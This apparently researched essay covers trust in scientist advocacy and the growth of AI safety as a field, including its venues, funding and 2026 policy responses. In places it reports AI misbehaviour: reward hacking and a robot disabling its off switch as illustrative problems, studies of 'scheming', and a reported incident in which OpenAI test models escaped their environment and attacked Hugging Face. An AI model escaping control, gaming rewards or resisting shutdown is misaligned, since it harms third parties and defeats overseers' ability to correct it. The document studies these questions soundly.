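In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and his colleagues at George Mason University ran what became the most widely cited experiment on the subject. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, written by one of them for The Conversation, describes how they asked 1,235 Americans to read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. Each person saw one of six versions of the post, which ranged from plain information to support for a particular policy. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that Wilson did not lose credibility by discussing policy options, urging people to act, or recommending limits on carbon dioxide from power plants. His credibility fell only when he called for new nuclear plants, and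 no version reduced trust in climate scientists as a group.

The experiment was too small to detect a minor loss. Researchers often measure such effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The usual measure is

*d* = (average rating in one group − average rating in the other) / standard deviation

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. With six equal groups, about 206 people read each post. Comparing two such groups gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if *d* is at least about 2.8 × √(2/206), or 0.28. Kotcher's result is therefore evidence against a large penalty for ordinary advocacy, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

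Readers did not see even Wilson's plainest post as fully neutral. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, note that people in an earlier experiment thought a scientist was trying to persuade them even when he gave only information, though less so than when he argued for a solution. The climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed Kotcher's 2017 study but warned in a commentary that it was no "green light" for scientists to say anything without thinking about the consequences (quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017).

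Endorsing a political candidate had a much larger effect. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden against Donald Trump in October 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans the following summer and showed half of them a summary of the endorsement. The other half read about the journal's new visual design. Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63. It raised Biden supporters' trust that the journal was well informed by only 0.11, and the change in their trust in its impartiality could have been due to chance.

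To measure behaviour as well as attitudes, Zhang offered everyone articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, as the Delta variant was spreading. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had not seen the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s article, compared with 23 per cent of those who had. Trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by much less, at 0.13 for being well informed and 0.16 for being unbiased. Belief in climate change hardly moved.

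Reading about the endorsement of Biden did almost nothing to change people's views of which candidate would have handled the pandemic better. The timing weakens this evidence, because Zhang ran the experiment almost nine months after the election, when most people had probably settled their views of both men. The same endorsement might have persuaded a few undecided voters in October, before the election.

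### Marches and arrests

Newer experiments test activism, which Thürmer and colleagues define as direct public action, such as a protest or campaign, rather than recommending a policy through the usual channels. Supporters hope activism will do more than another report. *The biospheric emergency calls for scientists to change tactics* (Racimo and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who risk arrest can arouse concern and sympathy in ways that other methods often can't.

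In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) found neither the feared harm nor the hoped-for benefit. In October 2024 they gave 2,856 Americans a short news article about a protest against offshore drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade at which police made arrests. In one version only ordinary citizens took part, in another an environmental scientist endorsed the protest, and in a third he joined it.

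Fraser's involvement did not reduce trust in environmental scientists in general. The data were about 38 times more likely if his involvement had no effect on that trust than if it had one. There was no sign of a separate backlash among Republicans. But his support did not increase opposition to drilling, support for the activists or donations to environmental groups.

Thürmer and colleagues found that activism hurt scientists' credibility in two experiments with a different design, in which each participant read about two environmental scientists, one an activist and one not. In July 2024, 491 Americans compared a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians with one who gave interviews and public lectures. They rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. They also thought the activist slightly more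 hypocritical, but agreed about equally with the two scientists' messages.

In September 2025, another 636 Americans read about a scientist arrested for helping to block a railway and one who stuck to research and teaching. This time the gaps were larger. The activist scored 5.42 for expertise, and the other scientist scored 6.24. People rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.71 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 8.15 for the other scientist's. Trust in the field fell by 0.25 standard deviations. People who described themselves as activists marked the arrested scientist down less than others did. Most people still rated the activist favourably.

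Thürmer and colleagues say their results conflict with earlier work because previous experiments included no scientist who stayed out of activism. This is a fair criticism of Dablander and colleagues' result for Fraser himself, since people rated him only when he had endorsed or joined the protest. It doesn't explain the result for environmental scientists in general, because people who read only about ordinary citizens rated them too. Nor does it easily explain a 2024 experiment by Ron Friedman, which both research teams describe as including a scientist who taught. That experiment found that a scientist's arrest made American students worry more about the climate without making him less credible.

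The study designs probably explain more of the difference. A person who reads about an arrested scientist and then about one with a clean record will notice the contrast, whereas Dablander and colleagues showed each person only one article. Many of those readers may barely have noticed Fraser. Only 29 per cent of the people who read one of the two versions that included him mentioned a scientist's support or participation when they summarised the article.

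Thürmer and colleagues' texts differed in more than the scientists' activities. In the first experiment, the activist said he saw no strong divide between his research and his activism, while the other scientist called himself a "neutral expert". Some readers may have rated the activist lower more for his remark than for going to rallies.

### From survey answers to real reactions

People can sincerely tell a survey that scientists should speak out and still trust a particular scientist less for doing so. A general question lets each person imagine advice they would welcome. Someone who wants experts to influence energy policy may be thinking of solar panels, and be annoyed when an expert recommends a nuclear plant nearby. Such a survey also measures whether people approve of advocacy, which is different from whether they believe the advocate. A voter might admire a scientist for getting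 arrested at a protest and still wonder whether she would publish a result that hurt her cause.

A single reading also can't show how long a loss of trust lasts, and Zhang did not check whether trust had recovered a week later. The damage might fade as people forget, or build up if a scientist keeps taking sides. Surprise also seems to matter, since Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. People who already saw the journal as partisan may have lost some trust in it before the experiment, which would then have measured only the rest of the loss.

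Average effects can also hide opposite reactions. In Zhang's experiment, Trump supporters made up about 40 per cent of the people he analysed, and Biden supporters about 60 per cent. For trust that American scientists are well informed, the overall effect of the endorsement was therefore roughly

0.40 × (−0.13) + 0.60 × 0.05 ≈ −0.02

That average combines a loss among Trump supporters with a small rise among Biden supporters that could be due to chance, so reporting it alone would suggest that the endorsement did no harm. Surveys from just before and just after the 2017 March for Science, a set of rallies across the United States, similarly found that liberals had become more positive about scientists and conservatives more negative. A field that needs money from governments of both parties has to consider the effect on each party's supporters as well as the average.

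American results may not apply elsewhere. Cologna and colleagues found that in most countries, political orientation had no clear link to trust in scientists. In parts of Eastern Europe, Southeast Asia and Africa, people on the right trusted scientists more than people on the left did. Dablander and colleagues cite research covering several countries, which found that activism raised scientists' credibility in some and lowered it in none.

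### Policies, parties and protests

Donner proposed a scale of advocacy on which statements become riskier as they include more judgements about what people should do. Describing the effects of warming is near the bottom, followed by supporting emissions cuts in general, supporting a particular policy and, near the top, telling people how to vote. Zhang uses this scale to explain why *Nature* lost trust although Wilson mostly had not.

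| What readers learned | Compared with | Change in trust, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| A scientist attends rallies and writes to politicians | A scientist who gives interviews and lectures | −0.15 (competence) |
| Police arrested a scientist at a blockade | A scientist who does research and teaches | −0.63 (expertise), −0.25 (the field) |
| *Nature* endorsed Biden: Trump supporters | News of the journal's redesign | −0.85 (journal well informed), −0.13 (US scientists well informed) |
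| *Nature* endorsed Biden: Biden supporters | News of the journal's redesign | +0.11 (journal well informed), +0.05 (US scientists well informed) |

The scale fits these results, but it can't explain why Wilson could recommend carbon limits without losing credibility but not nuclear power plants, since both are specific policies. How controversial the recommendation is probably matters as much as how specific it is. In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) showed almost 1,000 Dutch people a text about putting more plants in gardens, which few people oppose, written in either a neutral or an advocating tone. Readers found the advocating scientist more credible, mainly because they thought the scientist cared more about society. In another experiment, described by Thürmer and colleagues, climate scientists gained credibility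 by suggesting education campaigns, but the gain disappeared when they also called for regulation.

A party endorsement differs in kind from both sorts of policy advice. Someone can reject a carbon limit and still accept the scientist's measurements. But once a scientist endorses a candidate, the other candidate's supporters know which side she is on and have a reason to discount whatever she says next, even about vaccines. She is also no better qualified than anyone else to judge politicians, whereas a scientist who supports a policy within her own field can at least explain which evidence led her to it.

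RealClimate warns that critics often attack a scientist for advocating anything at all, to avoid saying which of her values they reject. That is sometimes true, but the Trump supporters in Zhang's experiment disagreed openly, and their loss of trust had practical consequences either way. Thürmer and colleagues suggest that scientists who protest should do so as private citizens, without presenting themselves as experts. Their experiments did not test whether the public would accept this distinction, and protesting this way would give up the authority that activists hope a scientist will bring.

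These experiments tested the public, whereas Carl Sagan's harshest critics were other scientists. Researchers today may be more tolerant. In one survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, only about 10 per cent of scientists worried that joining protests might conflict with their role. But scientists who approve of activism in a survey may still hesitate to appoint a colleague with a criminal record for blocking a railway.

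## AI safety's search for standing: framing, senior allies and venues

Carl Sagan risked an established reputation, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, had no university post. Most academics dismissed his subject as "very fringe", in David Krueger's words. People who wanted colleagues to take AI safety seriously tried methods that had helped older fields. They restated the danger in terms machine-learning researchers already used, won over some eminent scientists and looked for places to publish.

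When Transformer surveyed the field, Naomi Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. After applications rose twentyfold, MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, was almost as hard to get into as Harvard. But students' interest doesn't show that professors respect the field, and the spread of chatbots probably explains much of the rise.

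### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined machines far cleverer than people pursuing badly chosen goals. Nobody could run an experiment on such a machine. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five problems that engineers could test, illustrating them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, so they already belonged to the field they were addressing. They wrote about "accidents", meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend, and argued that people could discuss these productively without invoking superintelligence.

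| Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the fastest way to clean |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because people can't check every decision |
| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | Use habits from the office in a factory, where they are dangerous |

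Side effects are a good example of how they turned a vague worry into engineering. A designer can't list every vase the robot might break, but she can subtract a penalty for changing things:

score = reward for the task − *λ* × *d*(*s*, *s*₀)

Here *s*₀ is the room's initial state, *s* is its current state, *d* measures the difference and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that this robot would also try to stop anyone else from changing the room. It is better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but "nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Researchers could test such ideas on a simulated robot, and they didn't have to believe in superintelligence to find the failures interesting.

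Fairness researchers had similar advantages with the COMPAS data, which were public and easy to analyse. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) gives another reason why this kind of framing works. The study, based on 75 interviews with people who work on technology, found that practices that relied on numbers and automation had won AI ethics some legitimacy, while those that relied on lived experience had not.

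"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave less attention to part of the original fear. A machine that stops people from switching it off is central to the worry about losing control, but the paper's discussion of side effects mentions it only in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right". MIRI's main research programme started with the problems people understood least, because those seemed likely to need the most work, whereas Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were ready for experiments. Their approach could have drawn research away from the original concern, but they also expected the problems they chose to matter more as AI systems became more capable.

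A better objection is that some of the five problems hardly needed a movement to get them studied. A hospital that uses software to read X-rays has to know when an image is unlike those the software learned from, so companies already had a commercial reason to study distributional shift. Far fewer customers in 2016 were paying for ways to supervise machines that outperform their supervisors.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes a different criticism of the framework. It pairs three of the 2016 definitions with real cases and looks for aspects of each case that the framework handles poorly. Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by where the technical design went wrong, which makes it easy to overlook causes such as a company's decision to sell a system too early. Andrew Selbst and his colleagues had objected to fairness formulas for much the same reason.

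The framing worked partly because the experiments were cheap, but only some of them still are. Less than a decade ago, a university could train a language model on a handful of graphics chips. Transformer reports that by 2025, training a leading model took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Academics can still study smaller models or send questions to the large ones, but they usually can't examine the internals of the systems that worry people most. Krueger says researchers without such access feel their work is less relevant, although some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

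### Stuart Russell and later allies

In 2016 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. His support made AI safety respectable in a way that MIRI could not, and as a professor he could also supervise doctoral students. He worked with one of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, and two colleagues on the problem that Amodei and colleagues had mentioned in a parenthesis.

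They described it as a game. A robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to its owner. She knows *U*, but the robot does not. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let her decide. If she allows the action only when *U* is positive, then waiting is at least as good as anything the robot can do alone:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Waiting for its owner's decision has an expected value of 6, because she will stop the action if it is harmful. A robot that is unsure what its owner wants therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch. That reason disappears if the robot is certain, and weakens if the owner makes mistakes. The result isn't a method for building such a robot, but a sceptical computer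 scientist could read the proof in a few minutes and argue with its assumptions.

Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor at MIT. He is among the chairs of the alignment track for the January 2026 and February 2027 conferences of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, according to the calls for papers (AAAI 2025; AAAI 2026). A famous scientist's students can influence what a field publishes for decades after his endorsement stops being news.

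Later allies gave the field more influence outside universities. The best known is Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In October 2024 he became chair of a group working on the European Commission's code of practice for AI, about a year after a speech in the European Parliament repeated a warning that AI could cause human extinction (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026, *AI going rogue?*). The new Alignment Journal lists Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 for work in arithmetic geometry, among its advisers.

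Climate science's allies, including most of Jule Charney's panel, had more distance from their subject. AI safety's allies are just as eminent, but many of them now work on the problem or for the companies that build AI. Tsimerman is a professor in Toronto and a researcher on OpenAI's safety team. Benjamin Van Roy, a Stanford professor and one of the journal's senior editors, leads a team at Google DeepMind. Their jobs don't make them wrong, and an outsider might struggle to learn enough about leading models without a company's help. But a government would have trouble finding nine people with both the knowledge and the distance to form a panel like Charney's.

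### Workshops, a track and a journal

AI safety researchers first met mainstream machine-learning researchers at workshops attached to machine-learning conferences. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, runs a separate series of workshops. *London Alignment Workshop* lists earlier meetings in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and San Diego, the last four held around the time of large machine-learning conferences in those cities. Frickel and Gross would see these workshops as good places to meet recruits. But they add little to a young researcher's job applications, because workshops usually don't provide formal publications.

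Like the fairness community, researchers who study attacks on machine learning started their own conference. In *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Papernot (2022) invited papers for the new conference, SaTML, which he hoped would help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community". After the 2024 meeting, he was glad that people who had gathered at workshops now effectively had "their own home", according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Secure and Trustworthy ML 2024*. IEEE SaTML's call for papers for the March 2026 meeting in Munich includes attacks, defences, privacy and fairness among its subjects but doesn't mention loss of human control, so the conference mainly suits safety researchers whose work overlaps with security.

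Since 2025, AAAI has given alignment its own track, a middle option between a separate conference and ordinary papers at a general one. It is now one of only three technical tracks, according to AAAI. Reviewers ask whether a paper addresses a central problem in alignment and whether it engages with earlier alignment research, which a reviewer in a general track might not know. The organisers want the conference to treat alignment as "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

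The proceedings of the 2026 track, published by AAAI (2026), list 106 papers on a wide range of subjects. Two titles include "scalable oversight", and none mentions superintelligence, although the call for papers had named it as a topic. Other papers concern melanoma diagnosis, stock prediction, Chinese essay writing and the perception of colour. Titles are crude evidence of relevance, since the melanoma paper is about explaining a diagnosis and the organisers had asked for work on explanation. Many of the rest, on subjects such as jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards), fit the 2016 list of problems reasonably well, but few seem close to Bostrom's fear. The list doesn't show whether reviewers rejected such work or authors never submitted it.

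In *An Alignment Journal* (2026), Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel describe a journal they are starting for research that they say needs more careful checking than a blog post gets but has little chance at a machine-learning conference, for example because it doesn't improve a score on a standard test. Its stated purpose is to address the challenge of designing a superintelligent AI that shares human values. A paper's main claim must still matter after "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The editors will normally reject new benchmarks, attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and findings about the inside of one model that make no formal claim.

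Those rules keep the focus on the founding problem better than any other venue's, but they also narrow the range of contributors. The editors say they are unlikely at first to review papers on ethics, governance or the effects of AI on society. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field's boundaries affect what its members read and whom they work with, and that journals and conferences strengthen these effects. They want people who study bias or surveillance to work more closely with people who study catastrophes, which would be harder if a journal published only the second group.

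### Why many researchers prefer their own forums

Many alignment researchers publish on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who want to reason better, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. The usual explanation is that posting there is faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world".

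| Venue | Main subject | How long authors wait |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI alignment track | Alignment, broadly defined | 101 days from full paper to decision in 2026 |
| SaTML | Security, privacy and fairness of machine learning | Six months from submission to the 2026 conference |
| Alignment Journal | Theory that may apply to superintelligence | About a month to publication, as an eventual goal |
| Alignment Forum | Alignment | Almost none |

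Delays in review did less harm to the older fields. Keeling's measurements were just as useful three months later, and the mathematics of the COMPAS dispute does not go out of date. But a finding about one chatbot may be mainly of historical interest by the time reviewers approve it. The journal's requirement that claims outlast any particular model is therefore a sensible way to handle the delay, though it excludes much of what safety researchers do.

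The editors also hope to make review faster by paying for it. Under a trial schedule from the Alignment Journal, a reviewer would earn $600 for an ordinary review of a 20-page paper within three weeks, or $1,500 for an excellent review within two weeks that included a summary for readers. At a small conference in 2025 that paid reviewers, the first reports arrived promptly but later replies to authors were slower. The founders admit that other academics might see the payments as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. The journal began by inviting papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026, so it is too early to know whether university hiring committees will care about a publication there.

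In 2023 Krueger listed reasons besides speed that safety researchers outside universities had given him for not submitting papers. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy and nobody wanted to write them. The first reason is the most worrying for a field seeking standing, because the people it has yet to convince don't already work with it.

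Peer review in machine learning is also not very good. Reviewing is unpaid and the papers are difficult. Some academics now have chatbots do it for them, a practice the organisers of ICML have condemned. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, says that researchers have usually seen the important papers on Twitter before the conference starts. Skipping review is therefore a smaller break from the norms of their discipline for safety researchers than it would be for medical researchers.

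The forums have their own barriers. Even researchers who work on alignment for a living must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Alignment Forum. Krueger wrote that some established academics look at LessWrong and conclude that its members are very confident but know little. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, keep rediscovering existing methods. When MacKinlay and Riedel announced their journal, a reader told them that phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" seemed to be addressed to LessWrong, and they replied that this was mostly just how they talked.

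The most detailed account of this world is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). It describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The community sustains itself through online forums, careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, takes a job at an AI company and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. At every step she meets people with similar views about which dangers matter. In a 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz, Shazeda Ahmed asked how human-level AI went from a niche thought experiment to something policymakers treat as inevitable.

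Every field recruits like this to some extent, as Henry Manne did with his seminars for judges. How someone came to a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. The more serious problem is that agreement within such a group is weak evidence. If twenty researchers expect superintelligence soon because they all read the same few forecasts, an outsider learns less from them than from twenty people who reached that view separately.

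Shared enthusiasm can also steer research. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, calls the recent rush into mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blames the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and some grantmakers. He has a rival research programme, but Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some interpretability work. Transformer also quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. The critics think worried scientists could make the same mistake with AI, and they want stricter methods because they take the danger seriously.

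### Should safety be a separate field?

Transformer argues that AI safety should behave more like an ordinary academic field. Peer review, credentials and years of training slow scientists down, but they help them earn public trust. Researchers who work outside that system avoid the delays but give up that trust. Outside reviewers might also have caught some of the field's overconfident claims.

Some people who want AI safety to succeed are wary of making it a separate discipline. They fear it would end up like computer security, with one group building dangerous systems while another watches in alarm and patches the worst holes. They think alignment papers should appear at NeurIPS and ICML, where the people who build AI will read them, and that safety should seem as normal as possible to engineers who have no interest in effective altruism.

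The history of computer security is better evidence for the fear than for the remedy. Secure kernels sold badly because most customers had little use for them, and holding the symposium somewhere else would not have changed that. Microsoft yielded to public embarrassment, and companies improved their face-analysis software after a paper appeared at the separate fairness conference. Builders seem to respond to customers and bad publicity at least as much as to papers at their own conferences.

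AI safety is also less separate from the people building the systems than computer security was. Companies that develop AI do much of the safety research themselves, so the field's dependence on them is as much a danger as its distance from them. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers before publication and commented mostly on how they would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start. Another former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would become were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. The Pentagon classified the Ware report, but it wanted to know how its computers could fail.

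Other sceptics worry more about what universities reward than about where safety researchers publish. They argue that the hardest parts of alignment need people who concentrate on them, and that academics trying to improve benchmark scores will seldom help by accident. The usual reply is that universities have so many researchers that even slightly relevant work adds up. If 1,000 academics each contribute a twentieth as much as a specialist, together they contribute as much as 50 specialists.

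That sum works only if one kind of progress can replace another. Suppose, for illustration, that safety requires solving two separate problems, robustness and oversight, with chances of success of 90 per cent and 10 per cent. The chance of solving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 per cent. If many more academics raise the first chance to 99 per cent, the chance of solving both rises only to 9.9 per cent. Raising the second chance to 20 per cent instead would double it to 18 per cent. Someone could therefore welcome the growth of academic safety research and still think that most of it addresses the wrong problems. Grants for alignment itself, such as the first 60 from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), may draw some academics towards the neglected part.

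Peer review would be the easiest of these traditions to copy, but it depends on access to the data or system being studied, which reviewers in the older fields often had. Barenstein found the mistake in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS because the data were public. If only the company can run a model, a reviewer of the company's paper may find a flaw in the argument but can't repeat the experiment.

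## AI safety after the shocks: state interest, money and public warnings

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI safety had a few eminent allies, some workshops and one main circle of donors. Within a year, officials in Washington and London were discussing whether AI might wipe out humanity. The field's slow work on framing and recruitment helps explain why people already had a theory of the danger, but it can't explain why official interest grew so suddenly.

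### ChatGPT's release as an event

The release of ChatGPT showed the public what language models could already do, so it was more like the prototypes that Snodin and Kinniment found in all eight of their successful fields. It was not a focusing event in Birkland's strict sense, because it did no sudden, visible harm. ChatGPT gave officials a reason to worry, but it also gave investors a reason to build AI faster, because a prototype mainly shows that a technology works.

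The US government was already interested in AI. A national advisory committee ordered by Congress first met in May 2022, according to a Brookings transcript (2023). But danger had not been prominent in federal planning. *Looking through a policy window*, a review of 63 federal strategy documents from 2016 to 2020, found minimal attention to focusing events (sudden events that draw attention to a problem) or to signs of social and ethical problems.

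*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that Britain then changed its approach to AI because people saw the new models as a crisis that threatened humanity. In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models. Neither country had such a body before ChatGPT. ChatGPT alone doesn't explain these changes, because between its release and the summit OpenAI also released the more capable GPT-4 and researchers issued several public warnings.

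Research grew too. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics.

| Year | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The share had already tripled between 2020 and 2023. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about

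1.5% × 3^(2/3) ≈ 3.1%

in 2025, roughly half the actual figure. Something therefore sped up the growth, although researchers had written some of the 2023 papers after ChatGPT appeared, so the true earlier trend may have been slower. Fear need not be the main reason for the extra papers. Chatbots also gave researchers something new and interesting to test.

The effect on funding is harder to measure, both because Transformer's figure for Coefficient Giving's grants starts in January 2024 and because the foundation was already interested in the field in 2017.

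Official alarm faded, much as Downs would have predicted. By March 2025, Axios (2025) reported, the top AI companies had stopped asking for regulation and were talking about growth and beating China. That year the US and UK governments dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. But the institutes survived, as Downs would also have expected.

### Government action in 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order specified that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto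 AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), observers called this the first real case of loss of control. The incident came closer to Birkland's definition than ChatGPT had, because it was sudden and harmful, though the immediate damage was limited.

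Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a bill in Congress that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions, and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

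The attack can't explain the June measures, which came first, and it was only one cause of what followed. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites unnamed sources who said that a worried Anthropic researcher's resignation was the main motive for one bipartisan Senate bill. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). But they had not reached agreement, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump still opposed regulation.

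By 4 December there were three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Where it differs |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
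| SAFE AI Act (a draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some harms and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of these proposals has become law. An agency could act on its own authority while Congress was divided, as happened after Three Mile Island. By Birkland's two-year standard, it is too early to say how much the July attack will change.

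### Who pays, and who decides what outsiders see

Philanthropists still pay for most of the AI safety research done outside companies. Coefficient Giving alone has granted more than $205 million since January 2024, by Transformer's count. The training programmes that bring people into the field depend on the same few donors. US federal agencies have paid for little alignment research, though Britain's institute has begun giving grants for it.

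AI companies pay for research mainly by employing the researchers. The average stipend for a doctoral student in computer science is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, so universities have trouble competing for young people who have not yet chosen a subject. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Six leading American universities produced 795 and five companies produced 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for such work than any of the universities.

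Academics could study fairness without Amazon's money or help, but safety researchers depend on AI companies for access to the leading models. A company can therefore influence their work without funding it. It can also restrict what its own staff publish. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind became stricter about publication from around 2022, as they began to sell products.

Two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models, investigated the July attack and published their findings in August. They reported that OpenAI had missed several chances to notice its models' behaviour, going back to May. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found the limits of the investigation even more worrying than its details.

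Two companies have since given outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

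These terms are a real improvement on a company reviewing its own work. They are still weaker than bank examination, because METR relies on an agreement with the company it is examining, while a bank examiner has legal authority. The agreements also cover only a handful of organisations, so they do little for a university researcher who wants to check a published result. The SAFE AI Act would come closer to the banking model.

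### What the public warnings did

In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was short enough to fit the brief television reports that had frustrated Stephen Schneider, and it recommended no policy. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the subject reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley Park summit. Later appeals went further, including one in October 2025 in which scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely.

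Critics said that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that AI was already causing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, some read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such disasters by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In one experiment they led people to rate present harms as less serious, but the next experiment did not repeat this result. The experiments measured what individuals worried about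 after reading a few headlines, so they can't show whether governments or donors were distracted.

A longer argument may have more effect, at least on a willing audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard talk. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development went unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to change their minds more. But the respondents had chosen to attend and were already very worried, the study had no comparison group, and one of its authors works at MIRI.

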